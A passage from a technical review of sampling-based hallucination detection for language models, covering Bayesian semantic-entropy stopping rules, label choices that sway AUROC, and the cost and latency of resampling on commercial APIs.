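As a yes-or-no detector, the rule has an AUROC of about 0.71 on GSM8K and 0.61 on MATH. It caught more than half the errors with six to eight samples, but on MATH it also withheld 44% of the answers that would have been right. These figures are rough because one set had only nine errors and the other had 21, and Liu and colleagues note that the gains in accuracy aren't statistically established. The other methods in the experiment answered every question, so the experiment doesn't show whether the rule detects errors better than an agreement threshold on eight fixed samples.

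Stopping rules with formal guarantees need considerably more samples. A second version of *BARS* has proven limits on its errors, but it would need about 1,600 samples to certify a gap of 40 percentage points between the two leading answers. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) describes another guaranteed rule, which stops only when it can certify that one answer has an absolute majority. When Liu and colleagues ran it with a maximum of 16 samples, it used 15.8 on average.

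Mohandas tests for hallucination more directly, but without using agreement. An automatic verifier marks each sampled answer as valid or invalid. Sampling stops once a confidence interval for the model's error rate on that question lies entirely below a chosen limit (a pass) or entirely above it (a fail). With a limit of 40% and Llama 3.3 70B, the paper reports that every easy question passed after 9.3 samples on average and every hard one failed after 6.1. Those averages can't be right if the software followed the published formula, which needs at least 17 samples to pass a question even when every answer is valid, and at least seven to fail one even when every answer is invalid.

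## When can sampling stop because the uncertainty estimate is precise enough?

A detector that scores questions by entropy can also keep sampling until its entropy estimate is precise enough, whether or not the answers agree.

Rules of this kind are older than language models. Glynn's (2019) lecture slides on simulation describe one by Chow and Robbins, which recomputes the confidence interval after every observation and stops once the interval is narrower than a chosen width. This rule can stop too early if the first few observations happen to be alike, making the interval look narrow. To guard against this, Glynn inflates the estimated variance by an amount that shrinks as the sample grows. A consistency check can have the same problem after only three answers, because if they all match, the plain entropy is zero and the counts show no spread. *Knowing When to Stop* applies precision-based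 stopping to language model benchmarks and includes a similar safeguard, in which sampling becomes more cautious as measured performance approaches zero.

A Bayesian method starts with a prior distribution over the entropy and updates it after each answer, so a few matching answers never produce complete certainty. *Hallucination Detection for Generative Large Language Models by Bayesian Sequential Estimation* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2023) used Bayesian sequential analysis to limit how much outside evidence a detector retrieves. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) applied the Bayesian approach to resampling and semantic entropy.

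### A belief about how the answers divide

Suppose first that a model can express K meanings in reply to a question, and that K is known. The probabilities of those meanings are unknown, so the method describes them with a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over sets of shares that add up to one. It has one parameter per meaning. Each starts at a small value α (Ciosek and colleagues use 0.5) and grows by one whenever an answer has that meaning. After $c_j$ answers with meaning $j$, the belief is

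$$\text{Dirichlet}(\alpha + c_1,\ \dots,\ \alpha + c_K)$$

Every possible set of shares has an entropy, so a belief about the shares is also a belief about the entropy, $h$. With N answers, its mean is

$$E[h] = \psi(K\alpha + N + 1) - \sum_{j=1}^{K} \frac{\alpha + c_j}{K\alpha + N}\,\psi(\alpha + c_j + 1)$$

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large inputs. A longer formula gives the variance.

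With two possible meanings and two matching answers, the belief is Dirichlet(2.5, 0.5). The mean entropy is $\psi(4) - \frac{2.5}{3}\psi(3.5) - \frac{0.5}{3}\psi(1.5)$, or 1.256 − 0.919 − 0.006 = 0.33 nats. Plain counts would give 0. The table applies the same formulas to other outcomes.

| Answers so far (two possible meanings) | Mean entropy | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| None, or one | 0.39 | 0.056 |
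| Two, matching | 0.33 | 0.055 |
| Two, different | 0.55 | 0.023 |
| Five, all matching | 0.23 | 0.038 |
| Five, split 4–1 | 0.49 | 0.030 |
| Five, split 3–2 | 0.60 | 0.011 |
| Ten, all matching | 0.15 | 0.022 |

The first answer does not change the uncertainty estimate. The prior treats all meanings alike, so whichever meaning the first answer has, it gives no information about how evenly the model spreads its probability across meanings.

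The entropy estimate also becomes precise after fewer samples when answers disagree than when they agree. The entropy curve is nearly flat around an even split, so errors in the answers' shares hardly matter there, but it is steep when a share is near zero. If sampling stops once the variance falls below 0.025, two samples are enough if they differ, but nine are needed if they all match. Ciosek and colleagues want the opposite, with "harder" questions getting more samples. Two other parts of their method can reverse the order, so that differing answers get more samples than matching ones.

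### Lower bounds from token probabilities

With log-probability access, the software also knows how likely each sampled answer was. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of that exact wording, and a meaning must be at least as probable as all its distinct sampled wordings together:

$$b_j \ \ge \sum_{\text{distinct } s \text{ with meaning } j} p(s \mid x)$$

Here $b_j$ is the probability of meaning $j$, and $p(s \mid x)$ is the probability of wording $s$ given the prompt $x$. If the model answered "1932" with probability 0.6 and "In 1932" with probability 0.2, the meaning 1932 has a probability of at least 0.8. The probability may be higher because sampling may not have produced every wording of that answer yet.

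The method discards every set of shares that breaks a bound. No simple formula gives the mean and variance of the entropy over the remaining sets, so the software draws many random sets that satisfy the bounds, weights them by the Dirichlet density and averages their entropies. In the experiments, estimating the entropies took about 12 minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas generating the answers took over a week on a GPU.

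For the two matching answers above, the bound of 0.8 lowers the mean entropy from 0.33 to 0.20 and the variance from 0.055 to 0.023. Sampling can now stop after two answers instead of nine.

The bounds help less with long answers because a wording's probability falls as it gets longer. If each token has a probability of 0.95, a five-token wording has a probability of 0.77, a thirty-token wording 0.21, and a hundred-token wording 0.006, and a bound that low rules out almost nothing.

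### When the number of meanings is unknown

In practice nobody knows K. Ciosek and colleagues estimate how common each value is from 200 training questions, then rule out any value lower than the number of meanings already seen on the new question. The entropy estimate is an average over the remaining values, and its variance has two parts:

$$\text{Var}[h] = E_K\big[\text{Var}[h \mid K]\big] + \text{Var}_K\big[E[h \mid K]\big]$$

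The variance of the entropy estimate has two parts. The first is the uncertainty that would remain if K, the number of possible meanings, were known, and the second comes from not knowing K. The second can be much larger. Suppose a question is equally likely to have two or ten possible meanings, and the first two answers differ. The mean entropy is 0.55 if there are two meanings and 1.69 if there are ten. The total variance is 0.36, of which 0.33 comes from not knowing K. Uncertainty about K can therefore prolong sampling when answers vary widely in meaning.

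However, the method has a weakness: it removes impossible values of K but doesn't reweight the rest. Five matching answers are about 25 times as likely with two meanings as with ten, so Bayes' theorem would shift the odds heavily towards two, but the published method leaves them even. Without token probabilities, its estimate after five matching answers would be 0.79 nats, compared with 0.27 from the full Bayesian calculation.

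The Dirichlet prior also strongly favors certain entropy values before any data arrive. *Low probability states, data statistics, and entropy estimation* (2022) warns that Bayesian entropy estimators contain assumptions that their users usually leave unstated. In the earlier example, a model gives one meaning 90% of the time and ten others 1% of the time each, so the true entropy is 0.56. With K set to 11 and α to 0.5, the expected entropy under the prior is 1.76. After ten answers that split nine to one, the estimate is still 1.28, while plain counts give 0.33, which is closer to the true value. A bound from the leading answer's probability would correct much of this error, but no such bound exists for a text-only model.

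Ciosek and colleagues tried α at 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 with Llama 2 on TriviaQA and found that detection hardly changed. This suggests that α has little effect on how questions are ranked, but it could still affect the entropy estimates and the variances used to decide when to stop.

Estimating the prior on K also requires sampling. The training questions need no graded answers, but each had 100 stored generations. If the prior used all of them, it required 20,000 answers for each combination of model and question set. Saving about five answers per question would offset that after roughly 4,000 questions.

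### The stopping test

Sampling should stop once

$$\text{Var}[h] \le \gamma$$

where γ is the largest variance the developer will accept. The preprint prints the inequality the other way round, in both the text and the pseudocode. Read literally, it would tell the software to stop while it is still very unsure and continue once it is sure. The surrounding explanation leaves no doubt about the intention, since it describes a larger γ as accepting a poorer estimate in exchange for fewer samples.

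### How many samples the Bayesian estimate saved

Ciosek and colleagues tested three models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral Small 24B) on TriviaQA, SQuAD, Natural Questions and SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems. For each of the twelve model-dataset pairs, they generated 100 answers to each of 1,000 questions, used 200 questions for the prior and tested on the other 800. To simulate smaller budgets, they drew at random from the stored answers. They used the sampling temperatures from the original work on semantic entropy, and counted the answer under test as correct if its word overlap with the reference answer was high enough.

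The preprint gives AUROCs for every fixed budget from one to ten. Averaged over the twelve combinations, some of them are:

| Samples per question | Bayesian estimate | Standard semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.703 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.749 | 0.685 |
| 5 | 0.781 | 0.765 |
| 9 | 0.795 | 0.785 |

The Bayesian estimate with five samples nearly matches standard semantic entropy with nine. Each method used a fixed number of samples per question, so most of the reduction in samples doesn't depend on adaptive stopping.

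In the main experiment, the number of samples varied between questions, and the Bayesian estimate had a higher AUROC than the other entropy estimators at every average number of samples. In their preprint's abstract, Ciosek and colleagues report that the method needs 59% of the samples Farquhar and colleagues used to match their AUROC. They give the figure as 53% in the abstract of the final version, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. If the comparison is with the usual ten samples, 53% is an average of about 5.3 samples per question.

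The error bars in the preprint are often less than 0.01 either way, but they come from redrawing the stored answers to the same questions, so they are exactly zero for the two methods that need no resamples. A different set of 800 questions could shift an AUROC of 0.75 by about 0.03 up or down. Much of that error would cancel when two methods are compared on the same questions, but the 0.064 advantage with two samples is still more secure than the 0.016 advantage with five.

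### The gain with one or two samples comes from token probabilities

Ciosek and colleagues call it counterintuitive that their estimate is useful with a single sample, when there are no other answers to compare. In their formulas, one answer's meaning carries no information about the entropy, so the score depends only on the probability of that answer's wording. If that probability is close to one, the entropy must be close to zero. With one sample, the method is therefore a single-pass confidence score, and its AUROC of 0.703 doesn't measure how well consistency detects hallucinations.

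With two samples, the answers either match or differ, so any estimate based only on counts gives just two scores and ranks the questions exactly as plain entropy does. Plain entropy averaged 0.677 in this experiment, so the whole improvement to 0.749 must come from the token probabilities, which separate questions that would otherwise tie.

Standard semantic entropy also uses token probabilities, but it rescales them to add up to one. When all the answers share a meaning, that meaning's rescaled probability is 1 and the entropy is 0, whether the original probabilities of the wordings added up to 0.9 or 0.001. The Bayesian method keeps the original probabilities, so it can distinguish these cases.

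A developer with text-only access gets none of this benefit at two samples. The preprint describes a version that uses only the counts, but its results tables cover only the version that uses probabilities. With more samples, there are more possible cluster patterns, and a count-based version could rank them differently, but the earlier comparisons of entropy corrections suggest this would gain little.

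With very few samples, simpler single-pass scores sometimes did better than the sampling-based estimate. With Mistral on Natural Questions, the one-sample estimate had an AUROC of 0.635. The log-probability of the low-temperature answer scored 0.695, and asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.731. Ciosek and colleagues report that with Mistral their adaptive method needed an average of at least three samples to beat both.

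### Steering the samples towards other meanings

Ordinary resampling often repeats an answer the software has already seen. In *Efficient Hallucination Detection*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) keep the Dirichlet belief, the probability bounds and the variance test, but choose the later samples deliberately.

Their method works as follows:

1. The model gives one ordinary answer at temperature 1.
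2. The software removes each token in turn and measures how much the meaning changes. A token's importance is one minus the similarity between the full answer and the shortened one.
3. It calculates a perplexity in which important tokens count for more, and uses this as the expected number of meanings in a Poisson prior on K.
4. It updates the beliefs about K and the entropy, and stops if the variance is below γ.
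5. Otherwise, it picks a random earlier answer, replaces an important token with one of the model's three likeliest alternatives, and lets the model continue from there. Then it returns to step 4.

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about its tokens. A perplexity of 2 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Suppose the model answers "It opened in 1932", where the year is one token with a probability of 0.5 and the other three tokens have a probability of 0.99 each. Ordinary perplexity is only 1.2, because it averages the uncertain year with three tokens the model was nearly sure of. Perplexity weighted by importance is 2 if the year has all the importance. The Poisson prior then gives a probability of 31% to one meaning, 31% to two meanings and 21% to three.

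Unlike Ciosek and colleagues' version, this prior needs no training questions up front. But it is noisy, because in the experiments it came from a single random answer. If the model had answered 1929, a year with a probability of 0.1, the expected number of meanings for the same question would have been 10. Sun and colleagues then limit the effect of this noise by reweighting K by how well each value fits the answers, which Ciosek and colleagues do not do. A run of matching answers therefore counts against a large K.

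Steering makes rare answers appear too often, so each steered answer counts for less than one. Its weight is the probability the model gave to the substituted token:

$$w = p(t' \mid \text{preceding tokens})$$

In the bridge example, suppose the software replaces 1932 with 1934, which had a probability of 0.3. With two possible meanings and α at 0.5, the parameters become 1.5 for 1932 and 0.8 for 1934. The software then scales them to 1.96 and 1.04 so that they total 3, as they would after two ordinary answers. The estimated shares are now about 65% and 35%, close to the 5-to-3 ratio of the token probabilities. Two ordinary answers that differed would have suggested an even split.

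One steered sample can reveal an alternative answer that might take dozens of ordinary resamples to appear, but the sample is wasted if the new token only leads to another wording of the same answer.

### Results with steered samples

The experiments tested three open-weight models on four question sets: CoQA (conversations about a passage), TriviaQA, SimpleQA, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The main baseline was SDLG, an earlier method by Aichberger and colleagues that also substitutes key tokens but draws a fixed number of samples. Each cell gives the AUROC of semantic entropy, SDLG, and Sun and colleagues' method, in that order.

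| Model | Question set | 2 samples on average | 5 samples on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | CoQA | 0.609 / 0.618 / 0.695 | 0.683 / 0.688 / 0.748 |
| Llama 2 7B | TriviaQA | 0.710 / 0.724 / 0.835 | 0.795 / 0.827 / 0.897 |
| Llama 2 7B | TruthfulQA | 0.621 / 0.635 / 0.732 | 0.713 / 0.724 / 0.795 |
| Llama 2 7B | SimpleQA | 0.796 / 0.891 / 0.895 | 0.930 / 0.956 / 0.959 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CoQA | 0.699 / 0.648 / 0.738 | 0.756 / 0.769 / 0.799 |
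| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 0.759 / 0.741 / 0.855 | 0.866 / 0.850 / 0.913 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TruthfulQA | 0.642 / 0.655 / 0.753 | 0.741 / 0.750 / 0.818 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SimpleQA | 0.825 / 0.830 / 0.913 | 0.930 / 0.934 / 0.942 |
| Mistral Small 24B | CoQA | 0.658 / 0.669 / 0.762 | 0.758 / 0.765 / 0.825 |
| Mistral Small 24B | TriviaQA | 0.689 / 0.703 / 0.872 | 0.790 / 0.817 / 0.928 |
| Mistral Small 24B | TruthfulQA | 0.661 / 0.673 / 0.773 | 0.765 / 0.772 / 0.839 |
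| Mistral Small 24B | SimpleQA | 0.725 / 0.737 / 0.772 | 0.868 / 0.873 / 0.871 |

The new method has the highest AUROC in 23 of the 24 comparisons. In the abstract, Sun and colleagues claim that it needs about 50% fewer samples at low budgets. The table supports this, since the method's mean AUROC over the twelve rows is 0.80 with two samples on average, the same as semantic entropy's with five.

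The paper's percentages mix relative and absolute improvements. The average improvements over SDLG, 12.6% with two samples and 6.3% with five, are relative and correspond to AUROC gains of 0.089 and 0.051. The largest improvement, 16.9% on TriviaQA with Mistral, is an absolute difference of 0.169.

Sun and colleagues also removed parts of the method, using Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA:

| Version | 2 samples | 5 samples |
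|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.855 | 0.913 |
| No steering | 0.823 | 0.892 |
| K fixed at one more than the meanings seen | 0.812 | 0.878 |
| Bayesian estimate, fixed number of samples | 0.798 | 0.885 |
| No Bayesian estimate, fixed number of samples | 0.759 | 0.866 |

The Bayesian estimate by itself adds 0.039 with two samples and 0.019 with five. Adaptive stopping appears to add 0.057 and 0.028, but the paper doesn't make clear whether the version with fixed sampling kept the steering. If it didn't, these figures also include the benefit of steering. The results come from one model and one question set, with no error bars.

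The version without steering matters most to users of commercial models, because few closed APIs allow what steering requires: the most likely alternatives at each position and a way to make the model continue from a changed beginning. The version without steering needs only log-probabilities, and it still beats semantic entropy by 0.064 with two samples and 0.026 with five.

Sun and colleagues don't compare their method with that of Ciosek and colleagues. Both papers tested Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA with two samples. Ciosek and colleagues improved on standard semantic entropy by 0.064 and Sun and colleagues by 0.125, but the two teams labelled hallucinations differently, which affects the scores.

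### Labels that favour disagreement

Sun and colleagues sampled three answers to each question and asked GPT-4.1 to judge them. A question counted as a hallucination if any of the three answers contradicted the reference answer, so the questions counted as correct were mostly ones on which the model's answers agreed.

If a model gets a question right 80% of the time, the usual procedure of grading one low-temperature answer will probably mark it correct. Under the three-answer rule, the same question counts as a hallucination 49% of the time. Its entropy is also fairly high, so switching rules turns a likely false alarm into a likely success.

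The choice of labeling rule can change the AUROC substantially. Suppose a model is always right on 50% of questions, right 80% of the time on another 20%, right 20% of the time on another 15%, and gives the same wrong answer every time on the remaining 15%. Suppose also that when its answers to a question vary, they have only two possible meanings, and that the detector knows the exact entropy. With the same model and detector, the AUROC is 0.61 if the label depends on the model's most common answer and 0.72 under the three-answer rule.

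This may help explain why semantic entropy itself scores so well in the table, reaching an AUROC of 0.93 on SimpleQA with both Llama models. Hamidieh and colleagues measured only 0.59 on SimpleQA for GPT-4o's self-consistency, although the models and scores differ. SimpleQA is also very unbalanced under the three-answer rule. Llama 2 "hallucinated" on 98.5% of the questions, so its AUROC depends on the few it got right all three times, which would be about 65 even if the experiment used all 4,326 questions.

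All the methods in the table were scored against the same labels, so the labels can't explain all of the new method's advantage. But a method designed to find disagreement quickly should gain more than the others from labels that reward disagreement. It therefore remains uncertain how much the new method improves performance on the usual task of judging the one answer a user sees.

### An average budget is not a limit

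Both papers report the number of samples in their adaptive experiments as an average over questions. Sun and colleagues show how the number varied between questions for Llama 3.1 8B when the average was five. On CoQA, many questions needed only one or two samples, so others must have needed far more than five. For example, if half the questions averaged 1.5 samples, the other half would have averaged 8.5. On SimpleQA, the counts clustered near the budget limit because the uncertainty persisted.

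They also adjusted γ until the average number of samples matched the number the other methods used. A developer has to choose γ in advance and won't know the average until the questions arrive. If a new batch contains more hard questions, sampling will cost more. Setting a maximum number of samples limits the cost, but the estimates for the hardest questions will then be less precise than the developer asked for.

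When sampling stops after one answer, that answer has had no consistency check. The software accepted it because the model gave its wording a high probability. An error that the model makes consistently also gets a high probability, so precision-based stopping draws the fewest samples for some of the questions where a second model or a rephrased prompt might have helped.

### Precision can exceed what the decision needs

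A detector only has to determine whether the entropy is above or below its threshold. In the example with two or ten possible meanings, the variance after two different answers was 0.36, above the limit of 0.025, so the variance test would keep sampling. But the same belief already gives a 96% probability that the entropy is above 0.3 nats, so a developer using that threshold could flag the question after two answers.

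Using only the Dirichlet belief, the software could stop sampling once, say, 95% of the belief lay on one side of the threshold, and keep further samples for questions whose estimates are close to it. The methods in both papers stop on variance alone, so the number of samples this rule would save on real questions is unknown.

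## What do the extra calls cost in money and time on a closed API?

Providers of closed models charge by the token, with one price for input (the prompt) and a higher one for output (the text the model generates). If a check draws $N$ resamples and makes $M$ comparison calls, it costs

$$N\,\frac{t_{in}\,p_{in} + t_{out}\,p_{out}}{10^6} \;+\; M\,\frac{u_{in}\,q_{in} + u_{out}\,q_{out}}{10^6}$$

Here $t_{in}$ and $t_{out}$ are the numbers of tokens in the prompt and in an answer, and $p_{in}$ and $p_{out}$ are the model's prices in dollars per million tokens. Similarly, $u$ and $q$ are the token counts and prices for a comparison call, which can go to a cheaper model. The formula leaves out the cost of the original answer, which the user pays for anyway.

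The first term is proportional to $N$, so a stopping rule that halves the average number of resamples also halves their cost. The second term depends on the design of the check, and in some designs it is larger than the first.

### How many calls each design makes

The clustering that Farquhar and colleagues at OATML used compares between 9 and 45 pairs for ten answers. Two-way entailment tests each pair in both directions, which makes 18 to 90 one-way tests. If the clusters contain $n_1, n_2, \dots, n_K$ answers, in the order in which they first appeared, the number of pairs is

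$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} k\,n_k - K$$

For the earlier bridge question, with clusters of seven, two and one, this gives 11 pairs (22 one-way tests) if the largest cluster appeared first and the smallest last, and 23 pairs (46 tests) in the reverse order.

SelfCheckGPT compares every sentence with every resample, so checking eight sentences against 20 resamples takes 160 calls to the judge. A developer could cut this to 20 by asking about all eight sentences in each call, but Manakul and colleagues measured accuracy with one sentence per call.

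The method that checks long answers by turning their claims into questions makes the most calls. For each claim, Farquhar and colleagues used two calls to write six questions, then generated 18 short answers, three per question. Clustering the three answers to a question with the original claim means comparing three to six pairs of texts, each in both directions. Their 21 biographies contained 150 claims, so the experiment needed 300 calls to write questions, 2,700 short answers and at least 5,400 one-way tests.

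| Design | Answers to generate | One-way tests or judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, ten answers | 10 | 18 to 90 |
| Semantic entropy, five resamples plus the original | 5 | 10 to 30 |
| SelfCheckGPT, 8 sentences, 4 resamples | 4 | 32 |
| SelfCheckGPT, 8 sentences, 20 resamples | 20 | 160 |
| Questions about claims, per claim | 18, plus 2 question-writing calls | 36 to 72 |

The second row matches the default in UQLM, an open-source Python toolkit from the American healthcare company CVS Health. According to CVS Health's *Semantic Entropy* guide, the toolkit draws five resamples by default and includes the original answer in the clusters.

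### A short answer in dollars

The December 2026 prices below come from OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list, Anthropic's *Pricing* page and Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. The output price is five times the input price for every model in the table.

Suppose the prompt has 100 tokens and the answer has 30, about the length of the one-sentence answers in the 2024 semantic entropy experiments. The last two columns show the cost of ten resamples for each of 1,000 questions, first without reasoning and then with 300 tokens of reasoning before every answer.

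| Model | Input / output price per million tokens | No reasoning | 300 reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.75 / $3.75 | $1.88 | $13.13 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $5 | $35 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $3 / $15 | $7.50 | $52.50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Carbon | $4 / $20 | $10 | $70 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $20 | $140 |

The Gemini 3.8 Flash prices are introductory and double on 1 January 2027. Token prices are also only roughly comparable between companies, because each model divides text into tokens differently. Anthropic estimates that its newer models split the same text into about 30% more tokens than its older ones, so developers can estimate costs more accurately by counting tokens on the model they plan to use.

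The comparison calls can cost almost nothing or more than the resamples. Suppose each one-way test has 150 input tokens and 5 output tokens. Claude Haiku 5.5 charges $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, and OpenAI has listed GPT-6 Luna at the same prices. At those prices, the tests for 1,000 questions cost $0.32 if all the answers agree and $1.58 if they all differ. If GPT-6.2 Sol judges its own answers, the same tests cost between $6.30 and $31.50, which can be six times the cost of resampling without reasoning. If it also reasons for 300 tokens before each verdict, the tests cost up to about $300.

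With a cheap judge, then, a check with ten resamples costs little more than ten times the original answer.

### Reasoning tokens make each resample expensive

Providers bill a model's reasoning as output. Google Cloud's prices for output, for example, cover "response and reasoning". Because the model reasons again for each resample, the user pays for reasoning $N$ more times.

In the short example at $2 and $10, the answer's 30 visible tokens cost $0.0003, and 300 reasoning tokens would cost ten times as much. Ten resamples for each of 1,000 questions cost $5 without reasoning tokens, $105 with 1,000 reasoning tokens per answer, and $305 with 3,000.

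Where reasoning is always on, the developer can only reduce it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists five levels of reasoning effort, from low to max. A developer could generate the original answer at high effort and the resamples at low effort, but the resamples would come from a different distribution than the original. They might contradict a correct answer because the model reasoned less, or share a mistake that more reasoning would have avoided.

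Searching the web for the answer can cost about the same as resampling. Anthropic charges $10 per 1,000 web searches, plus the usual input price for the text they return. If a search adds 10,000 tokens, about four average web pages, a searched answer from Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs $0.01 for the search, $0.02 for the pages and $0.0035 for the prompt and answer. The total is about $0.034, compared with $0.035 for ten resamples with 300 reasoning tokens each. A search can also expose an error that the model repeats across samples, but only if the web has the right answer and the model uses it. Resampling remains useful for questions whose answers aren't online.

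### A long answer in dollars

Suppose a model writes an eight-sentence, 200-token biography in reply to a 100-token prompt. The biography would contain about 12 claims if they were as dense as in Farquhar and colleagues' biographies. The table gives the cost of checking this biography with GPT-6.2 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5. The costs in the last column include 800 tokens of reasoning before each biography and 300 before each short answer or verdict.

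| | No reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The original biography | $0.002 | $0.010 |
| 4 resamples, 32 judgments by a cheap model | $0.010 | $0.042 |
| 20 resamples, 160 judgments by a cheap model | $0.049 | $0.209 |
| 20 resamples, 160 judgments by the same model | $0.140 | $0.780 |
| 12 claims, 216 short answers, local entailment model | $0.136 | $0.784 |

These figures assume 275 input tokens for each judgment, because the judge reads a whole resample, and 200 for each short answer, because the prompt includes the biography so far. The cheap model judges without reasoning. The model that extracts the claims and writes the questions also runs without reasoning, and it costs the same $2 and $10.

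Asking questions about claims costs nearly three times as much as the 20-resample check with a cheap judge without reasoning, and nearly four times as much with it. The model reasons separately before each of the 216 answers, even though an answer may be only a few words long. On GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, where every token costs four times as much, asking the questions would cost about $3.13 per biography.

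The four-resample check costs a fifth as much as the 20-resample one, and in SelfCheckGPT's experiments it ranked passages almost as well.

### What the discounts change

Prompt caching can lower the cost of resampling, because the provider can process the shared prompt once, store the result and charge less each time it reuses it. The answers can still differ, since only the prompt is cached. On both GPT-6.2 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, storing a prompt costs $2.50 per million tokens instead of $2, and each reuse costs $0.10 per million.

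Caching makes little difference to the cost of short questions, which may be too short to store. Claude Opus 5, for example, caches only prompts of at least 512 tokens, according to the news article *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Caching saves much more on questions about long documents. Suppose the prompt includes a 10,000-token document, the answer has 200 tokens, and the model doesn't reason. Ten resamples then cost $0.22 without caching, of which $0.20 is for rereading the document. With caching they cost $0.035, including the extra charge for storing the prompt. If each answer also has 800 reasoning tokens, caching lowers the cost from $0.30 to $0.115.

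The provider can reuse only what it has already stored, so the resamples should start after the original request has filled the cache. They must also arrive before the cache expires, which takes five minutes on Anthropic's cheaper setting. Google adds a storage charge, which is $0.50 per million tokens per hour for Gemini 3.8 Flash until the end of 2026. Storing the 10,000-token document for an hour would cost half a cent.

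Some APIs can return several answers to one prompt through a parameter usually called `n`. If the provider bills the prompt only once, ten resamples in the short example cost 36% less without reasoning, but only 5% less with 300 reasoning tokens each. CVS Health recommends the parameter for speed, saying it makes generation substantially faster when the number of responses is large. UQLM leaves it off by default because not every model supports it. OpenAI's reasoning models up to GPT-5.2 reject any value above one, and newer ones may not support every parameter, according to OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference.

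**Batches and background requests.** Anthropic and Google charge half price for requests that can wait in a batch. Anthropic's discount combines with caching, so the document example would cost $0.0175. On GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and two other models, OpenAI takes 30% off background requests that can wait up to two hours and 40% off those that can wait up to eight. These discounts suit a team that checks yesterday's answers or measures a detector on graded questions, but they don't help when a user is waiting.

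UQLM makes its comparisons with DeBERTa, a small entailment model that runs on the developer's own computer, so the provider charges nothing for them. In the short example, this saves at most $1.58 per 1,000 questions compared with a cheap API judge, which may be less than the cost of running the computer. The stronger reason to use a local model is that it avoids up to 90 API calls per question, which would take time and count towards the provider's limits.

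The choice of judge also affects accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 for sentence-length answers because it agreed well with human raters. For the short answers about biographies, DeBERTa detected errors better, but they had to relax the test and count two answers as the same if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. By default, UQLM passes only the first 2,000 characters of each answer to DeBERTa, so DeBERTa can't detect a disagreement after that point.

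### How long a check takes

If the software requests all the resamples at once, they take as long as the slowest one. If it requests them one after another, their times add up. CVS Health lists higher latency as a drawback of semantic entropy but gives no measurements, so the times below are calculations.

*Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists Claude Opus 5's output speed as 52.8 tokens per second. At that rate, a 30-token answer with 300 tokens of reasoning takes about 6 seconds, and a biography with 800 tokens of reasoning takes about 19. Twenty such biographies would take about 19 seconds in parallel, or more than six minutes one after another.

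Stopping early saves calls only if the software waits for some answers before it requests more. The earlier Wald test, for example, distinguishes a 90% agreement rate from a 50% one. A fixed design needs 13 resamples to do the same. Suppose every call takes 6 seconds and the software applies the test to each batch in order, so the decision is the same under every sequential schedule.

| Schedule | Average calls, 90% agreement | Average time | Average calls, 50% agreement | Average time |
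|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 at once | 13 | 6 s | 13 | 6 s |
| One at a time | 8.6 | 52 s | 6.5 | 39 s |
| Batches of three | 8.9 | 18 s | 7.4 | 15 s |
| Batches of six | 10.1 | 10 s | 8.8 | 9 s |

Running the resamples in batches of three keeps most of the saving and takes about a third of the time. This wastes especially few resamples at 90% agreement because the test most often ends after six or nine, both multiples of three.

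Sending 13 ordinary calls at once is cheaper and faster than sending 8.6 calls one at a time with faster generation. Anthropic's fast mode for Claude Fable 5.2 generates up to 2.5 times as many tokens per second at twice the price. At that speed, the 8.6 calls would take about 21 seconds and cost as much as 17 ordinary ones.

A parallel check has to wait for its slowest call, so variation in call times slows it down. Suppose a call takes 6 seconds 90% of the time and 18 seconds otherwise, for an average of 7.2 seconds. The chance that at least one of ten calls is slow is 65%, so the check takes 13.8 seconds on average. With five calls, it takes 10.9 seconds on average.

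Requesting 12 resamples and using only the first ten to arrive would bias the check. On a reasoning model, the late answers are likely to be those with the longest reasoning, and they may disagree with the others more often. Abandoned calls can also cost money. Google Cloud normally charges only for successful requests, but since 13 November 2026 it has charged for Gemini 4 completions longer than 32,000 tokens even if the request times out.

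Comparing the answers also adds delay. If the software places answers into clusters one by one, each answer has to wait until the previous one has been placed. A faster method compares the first answer with all the others at once, groups those that match, and then repeats the process with the first ungrouped answer. This produces the same clusters with the same number of comparisons, but it needs at most one round per cluster. If the largest cluster in the bridge question came first, two rounds would replace 11 consecutive comparisons. With a cheap judge, the developer could also run all 90 one-way tests in a single round for about $0.0016.

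### Which API limits get in the way

Rate limits can force a parallel check to run partly in sequence. Providers restrict how many requests a customer can make in a given time, and Anthropic sets higher limits for customers on higher usage tiers. UQLM can cap the number of calls per minute, and its demonstration sets the cap at 100. The demonstration asks GPT-4.1-mini 200 multiple-choice questions and resamples each answer ten times, for a total of 2,200 answers. At one answer per call, this would take at least 22 minutes.

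At the same limit, the 20-resample biography check takes nearly two minutes if an API model makes the 160 judgments. With a local judge, only the 20 resamples count against the limit, and they use 12 seconds' worth of it. An application that receives 60 questions a minute and draws ten resamples for each needs 660 calls a minute, including the original answers, before any comparisons.

The extra calls achieved little in the demonstration. CVS Health reports that 78% of the answers that passed the discrete entropy threshold were right, compared with 77.5% of all the answers (the first figure covers only half the questions). This is partly because the tuning procedure chose a threshold lenient enough to let 98% of the right answers through, which also lets many wrong ones through. The guide lists individual results for five of the questions, and on one of them the model answered B in all 11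 attempts when the right answer was A.

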